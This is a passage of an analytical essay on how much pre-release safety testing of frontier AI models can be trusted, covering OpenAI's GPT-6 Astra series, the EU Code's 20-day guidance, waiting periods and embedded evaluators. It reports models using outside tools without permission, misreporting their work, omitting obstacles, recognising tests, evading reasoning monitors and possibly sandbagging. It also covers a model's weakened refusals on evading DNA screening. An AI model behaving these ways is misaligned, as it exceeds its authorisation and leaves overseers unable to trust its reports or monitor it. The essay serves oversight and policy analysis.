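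Persuasion needs separate treatment because later tests suggested a higher risk and OpenAI disputes them. A reader should weigh that dispute directly, since a general discount on the first test would ignore the most relevant evidence about it.

Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, so its D is zero and p does not change. The UK institute had three working days to test the model. A clean result from that test would lower a p of 20% to about 18%, or to about 15% if the institute's tests were ready to run on the first morning. The institute had no launch to protect, so r should be small, and r has little effect in a test this short.

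Most of the confidence has to come from Anthropic's own tests. If D was between 30% and 80% and r between 10% and 30%, the chance of a flaw after a pass is between 6.5% and 16.5%. Learning D would narrow this range more than learning r. With r fixed at 10%, raising D from 30% to 80% lowers the chance from 15.4% to 6.5%. With D fixed at 80%, moving r across its whole range changes the chance by about three percentage points. For this model, dates and a measured catch rate would therefore help a reader more than further assurance of the staff's integrity.

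### Launches that OpenAI delayed or stopped

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best available evidence that its tests can change a launch. In August it concluded that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it then paused Astra work that lacked its new safeguards until staff had made that work comply. It also introduced alignment tests that can block a model from internal use. According to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report, OpenAI had already slowed some development after the Hugging Face attack, including a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to release.

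The delay is a reason to lower r for Astra, because it shows that OpenAI's schedule could move. It doesn't justify raising D, because the company spent the delay largely on security and monitoring, and Apollo and SecureBio still had less than a week each for testing.

In the next and more drastic decision, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. In internal tests the model used outside tools and services without asking and wasn't honest about what it had done. On September 28, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). She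 added that the model was better than its predecessors at persisting when a task got difficult, so OpenAI gave up a real selling point as well as a planned release date.

The decision shows that OpenAI's tests could detect this kind of misbehaviour in at least one model, so GPT-6.1 Astra was in effect an accidental positive control. It also shows that people at the company didn't change this particular result to a pass.

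One such case should change r moderately. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to misread 5% or 50% of exposed flaws, which gives an average r of 27.5%. A stopped launch is nearly twice as likely if the rate is 5%, so seeing one lowers the average to 20.5%. For a later model with a p of 20% that passes a 20-day test, this change in r lowers the chance of a flaw from 9.4% to 8.3%. If the test lasts three days, the stopped launch makes almost no difference.

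Even that calls for caution. Jain's statement gave no scores, so the failure may have been too glaring to explain away, and a borderline result might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. It had admitted days earlier that its models had accessed two US government websites, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but objects that a private firm should not make that decision. His objection matters for estimating r because, if nobody outside OpenAI could have stopped the launch, its next decision depends on the same people having the same resolve.

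### What the stopped launch does not show about GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The earlier failure raises p, since a closely related model is now known to have had a serious flaw. OpenAI's willingness to scrap that model does not by itself show that it had good grounds for releasing the next. Engadget reported that OpenAI would keep the same base model for later versions, look for the root cause and use training that rewards the right behaviour.

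Suppose a reader thinks there was a 50% chance that the retraining failed to remove the flaw. A clean ten-day test would lower that to 30%, whereas it would lower a 20% chance to 9.7%. The retraining may also have lowered D. If OpenAI trained the model on situations like those in its tests, the model could have learned to behave well only in those situations. Tests that played no part in the retraining would help to show whether the flaw was removed or the model had only learned to behave well in situations like those in the tests.

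In passages of the card quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect and still slightly worse than GPT-6. Without GPT-6.1's scores or the level OpenAI required, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 easily met the standard applied to GPT-6.1, barely met it or was held to a lower one.

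GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Both are reasons to lower D for the alignment tests, however long they ran. thezvi suspects that the model also underperformed on the biology tests because it recognised that it was being tested. The mixed biology results fit that explanation, but they could also reflect differences between the tests.

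The evidence on biological safeguards is better. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on October 26, sent preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. It had 15 weekdays, compared with four business days for GPT-6 Astra. On the illustrative curve, with p at 20% and no misreading, a clean result after 15 days would leave a 6.5% chance of a flaw, compared with 16.7% after four days.

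SecureBio used the time to find a problem and check the repair. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade DNA screening when OpenAI's separate biological filters were switched off, although earlier models tested in the same way had refused them all. Sometimes it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and carried on, which could still teach a user a method that works on dangerous sequences. After SecureBio's preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full public safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the repair restored a second layer of protection against people who got round the filters or had permission to use the model without them.

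Four days might have been enough to notice the missing refusals, but not to wait a week for a repair and then test it. This episode is better evidence about GPT-6.2 than the GPT-6.1 decision is, because it concerns the model that customers received. It justifies a smaller discount on the claim about refusals in biology, but not on the claim that the model stays within its authorisation, which SecureBio did not test.

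*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published the day after the release, describes the wider changes. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release. OpenAI also prepares safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It says these requirements slow its releases. The changes would lower r if the reviewers can refuse approval in practice, and the GPT-6.1 decision suggests they can.

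OpenAI still had a commercial reason to hurry. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money. Bloomberg doesn't report that OpenAI had fixed the date in advance, so the timing alone should barely change r.

### Careful and careless developers

Taking 14 points off every finding from a short test would punish careful developers for their competitors' habits. A company that rehearsed its tests and repeated the important ones on the final version would get no credit for it, and would have less reason to do so again.

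The right inputs vary from case to case. Take two developers with the same ten-day window and a p of 20%. The careful one has its tests ready, checks the final version and has stopped a launch before, so a reader might put D at 57% and r at 5%. The careless one reruns old tests on an early checkpoint and has already announced its release date, so D might be 30% and r 40%. After a reported pass, the chance of a flaw is 10.3% for the first developer's model and 17.0% for the second's.

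The objection is still partly right, because a careful developer that publishes little will get the same default values as a careless one if outsiders can't tell them apart. The careful developer can usually fix this by publishing dates, staff hours and the version tested, or by letting outside evaluators publish them. The discount could also reward good paperwork instead of good testing, so details that an outsider has confirmed should count for more than those the developer only states.

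Choosing the inputs case by case also lets readers favour companies they already like. One safeguard is to write down p, D and r after reading how the developer tested the model but before reading its conclusions.

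## Minimum testing periods and published testing times

Readers can discount a finding from a short test, but only after the developer has decided how long the test lasts. Regulators, evaluators and developers have proposed rules that would apply earlier. Some would give testers more days, which can raise D, the chance that tests catch a serious flaw. Others would let someone outside the company stop a launch, which can lower r, the chance that people report an exposed flaw as a pass. Publishing testing times helps readers estimate D but doesn't directly change D or r.

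### The EU's 20 business days

The best-known figure is at least 20 business days, from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, agree in Appendix 3.4 to give testing teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The right length depends on the risk and on how new the testing method is. The appendix gives the 20-day figure as an example, describing it as "appropriate for most systemic risks" and methods. Systemic risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model and large-scale manipulation of people.

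The commitment is to allow adequate time, and the 20 days is guidance because it is only an example. The Commission defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary", so a company that allows less than 20 days should have a good reason. It could argue that ten days is enough to repeat a familiar test.

The commitment covers a developer's own teams and external evaluators. Both should also get versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs that make the model look less capable than it is. These resources could raise D as much as extra days would. The 20 days do not include time for the developer to repair a flaw and have it retested.

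CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is voluntary. Signing it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* site, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties the chapter covers. According to NPR, the Act recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it, so a company takes on that duty by signing the Code.

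Even a signatory can go without external evaluators in two situations. One is when the new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The company must foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no change in the model's design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible increases. The reference model must have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. Requiring a full assessment prevents most of the gradual increase in risk that a series of small updates can cause. The exception for older models leaves a gap, because GPT-4o could qualify as a reference model despite its one week of final tests, unless there were other grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The gap matters little for leading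 models, because they score far higher than GPT-4o.

The other exception is for a company that searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none. It must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The appendix gives no similar instruction for a company whose evaluators had only three days.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026, but external evaluators have still had less than 20 days. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its September release and 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra in October and November. Neither window proves a breach, because the 20-day figure is an example and other teams may have had longer. A regulator would probably have to show that the time was too short for a particular test, which is much harder than showing that it was less than 20 days.

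### The evaluators' own standard

The AEF-1 standard, published in 2025 by an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, contains the same number with a narrower scope. Chen (miclchen) quotes a passage from it saying that 20 business days or more "are often necessary" when evaluators assess "substantially novel systems". This describes how long good work usually takes, and an evaluator can accept less time and still follow the standard.

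AEF-1 applies only to the evaluators that adopt it, so a developer that offers them four days does not violate it. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, discloses how long it had to test each model. If the time or access was insufficient, it also explains how this probably affected its judgement of the risk.

For now, AEF-1 therefore mainly changes what readers can see. It might also raise D if it helped evaluators negotiate better terms, and Charnock and colleagues expect common standards to shorten negotiations. But an evaluator that insists on 20 days may lose its access, and the developer can launch anyway. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. He expects the shortage of time to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, wants laws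 that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be.

A legal minimum could differ between models. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access might be enough for a minor update, whereas a model with a large jump in ability might call for access to its internal workings and comprehensive information about it. The minimum number of days could vary in the same way. Developers would then have a reason to describe their models as minor updates, so the law would need a test of what counts as minor, like the EU's comparison with a fully assessed model.

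### Waiting before a model is used

In November 2026, Anna Wang proposed requiring developers to file each model version's fingerprint with an auditor and then wait a set number of days before using that version, even inside the company. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. Filing the fingerprint would establish which version of the model the developer had on a given date. Further training would change the fingerprint and require a new waiting period, so developers could no longer have one checkpoint tested and then release another with last-minute changes. But a fingerprint doesn't show that anyone tested the model, and evaluators would still need access to it during the wait.

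The benefit of waiting longer depends on how slowly flaws are found. The table uses the earlier illustrative curve and assumes no misreading and a 20% chance, before testing, that the model has a serious flaw. The last column assumes that, after set-up, discoveries take five times as long.

| Working days of testing | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | The same, with discoveries five times slower |
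|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| 20 | 4.6% | 14.4% |
| 90 | 2.4% | 4.8% |

Extending the wait from 20 days to 90 gains about two percentage points if testers find most flaws within a month, and almost ten if they find them slowly. GPT-4 would have been a slow case if testers really needed two months to find some of its dangerous abilities. Nobody knows which column better fits a new model. The rule would also have to specify working days or calendar days, because ten calendar days contain between six and eight weekdays.

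Anthropic has adopted a narrower wait. After its stock market debut in November 2026, the company announced that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait is meant to help prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. It gives testers time before a particularly risky use of the model, but D rises only if they spend that time testing.

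Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for a law that would make companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would then carry out mandatory tests, and regulators could block internal use as well as public release. None of the five principles Mathur lists sets a minimum number of days for testing. The law would mainly lower r, because the final decision would belong to regulators, who have no product to launch.

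### Internal use during the wait

Many safety rules apply only to public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* (AI Futures Notes, July 2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo leads, argues that delaying only the release could make the world less safe. During the delay, the company can use the model to develop a more capable successor. If that model has harmful goals, it could pass them on to the successor, and it may be too late to intervene by the time anyone tests the successor for release.

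The post adds that a long delay keeps the public ignorant of what AI can do and concentrates the best models in a few hands. Outside researchers also can't study those models or use them for safety work. Its example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on February 24, 2026 and had not released to the public four months later. The post argues that Mythos did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe, so the delay probably did more harm than good.

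METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that an AI model can cause harm before release if someone steals it, an employee misuses it or the model itself sabotages research. Pre-release testing works well for cars and toys, it said, because most of the danger is to the customer. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, and to keep pre-release tests, which it considered probably necessary but insufficient.

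These arguments are strongest against a rule that delays only the public launch of a model the company already uses heavily. They are weaker when the main danger is misuse by customers. The AI Futures post accepts that delay probably reduces such misuse in the short term, particularly for the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. It also concedes that public release can speed up AI research at other companies, which it considers plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing early, and acknowledges that delaying public release might be a step towards delaying internal use.

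Wang's proposal avoids the main objection because the wait comes before internal use. OpenAI has moved in the same direction by adding alignment tests that can block a model from internal use. The AI Futures post goes further for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, and favors releasing them publicly before companies use them for that research. Under such a policy, a test before public release would also come before the riskiest internal use.

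Limits on internal use are harder to enforce because outsiders can see when a product launches but not when an engineer first gives a model a task. Enforcing them therefore requires reliable logs or inspectors inside the company. These limits also can't prevent harm during testing itself, such as the Hugging Face attack.

### Delay and idle days

According to Mathur, Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei called substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart. He put the gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months. If only one company waited 90 days, it might lose its whole lead over an American rival. If every US company had to wait, their order would change less, though foreign competitors could still catch up.

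How much a waiting period slows companies down also depends on how they develop their models. A company that files a new version every week could keep using older ones in the meantime, so a ten-day wait would put it ten days behind without reducing the number of versions it produced. But if each model has to help build the next, the delays add up, so four generations in a year, each with a 14-day wait, would add eight weeks.

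A waiting period could discourage repairs. If testers find a minor flaw on the ninth day of a ten-day wait, fixing it would create a new version that needs its own ten-day wait, so the developer may prefer to leave the flaw in or mask it with an external filter. An exemption for urgent repairs would help, but companies could use it for ordinary updates. Returning to an older version would be easier because it would already have completed its wait, so OpenAI could still have withdrawn its sycophantic update within days.

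Companies could also let a minimum testing period pass without doing more testing. If evaluators get a working model only on day 11 of a 20-day period, they have ten days to test it, but readers may credit them with all 20. The rule would then make the finding look stronger than it is.

To prevent this, the minimum period could start when evaluators receive a working version with the access they need. The EU Code's commitments on staff and computing power also help, because they cover resources other than time. A minimum period does less to reduce schedule pressure, since a company could still announce a launch for day 21. The period would be more likely to lower r if an unresolved result automatically extended it.

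### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company with access like an employee's. Because they are already inside, they don't have to wait for a launch to begin testing.

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in mid-September. Accenture's evaluators are to have employee-like access, but Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate business relationship. NPR found that Anthropic's and Accenture's press releases did not address this potential conflict of interest. The promotional work could give Accenture a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic, which would limit how much its evaluators lower r.

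OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. The table is based on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
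| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | Narrower than the broad survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

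Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, compared with the three days it had to test Astra. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Transluce has six weeks, and both sides intend to follow this with another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

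thezvi welcomes the agreements and considers all four evaluators good choices, but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access. The three are in dispute with OpenAI, but readers can check much of their criticism against the published terms.

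Embedding evaluators can raise D by letting them do some of the work before the last few days. On the illustrative curve, a four-day test that finds no flaw leaves a 16.7% chance of one if set-up takes two of those days, and a 13.9% chance if the evaluators have already finished set-up. The gain could be larger if they had also studied earlier checkpoints and knew which behaviour to look for.

Continuous access doesn't lengthen the time between the final version and the launch. If training ends on Monday and the company releases the model on Friday, a team that has worked inside the company for months still has less than a week with the final version. Continuous access would eliminate short testing windows only if the company also had to wait after its last change to the model. OpenAI's agreements are also temporary, and they focus on alignment and monitoring, so they do little to help with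 a rushed biology test.

Embedded evaluators could also lower r if they saw the results before launch and could tell the public when managers dismissed a danger. Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest to this, since it would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Until outsiders can examine those decisions, the agreements are a better reason to raise D for the models they cover than to lower r.

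### Publishing the testing time

Publishing testing times is easy and does not require delaying a release. It would stop readers from trusting three days of testing as much as 20, although it would not improve a test that has already finished. It might also embarrass a developer into allowing more time to test the next model.

A developer could easily manipulate a testing period reported only as a number of days. It could report a month of access when its evaluators spent three weeks with an early checkpoint and only a few days with the final one. A useful disclosure would date each checkpoint, as METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max does. It would also list the tests the evaluators dropped and give the date the developer received the findings.

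Evaluators should be free to publish these details themselves, as SecureBio does. The EU Code gives the public limited help, because signatories don't have to publish even a summary of their report on a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer (European Commission). Those models are the most likely to have had a short test.
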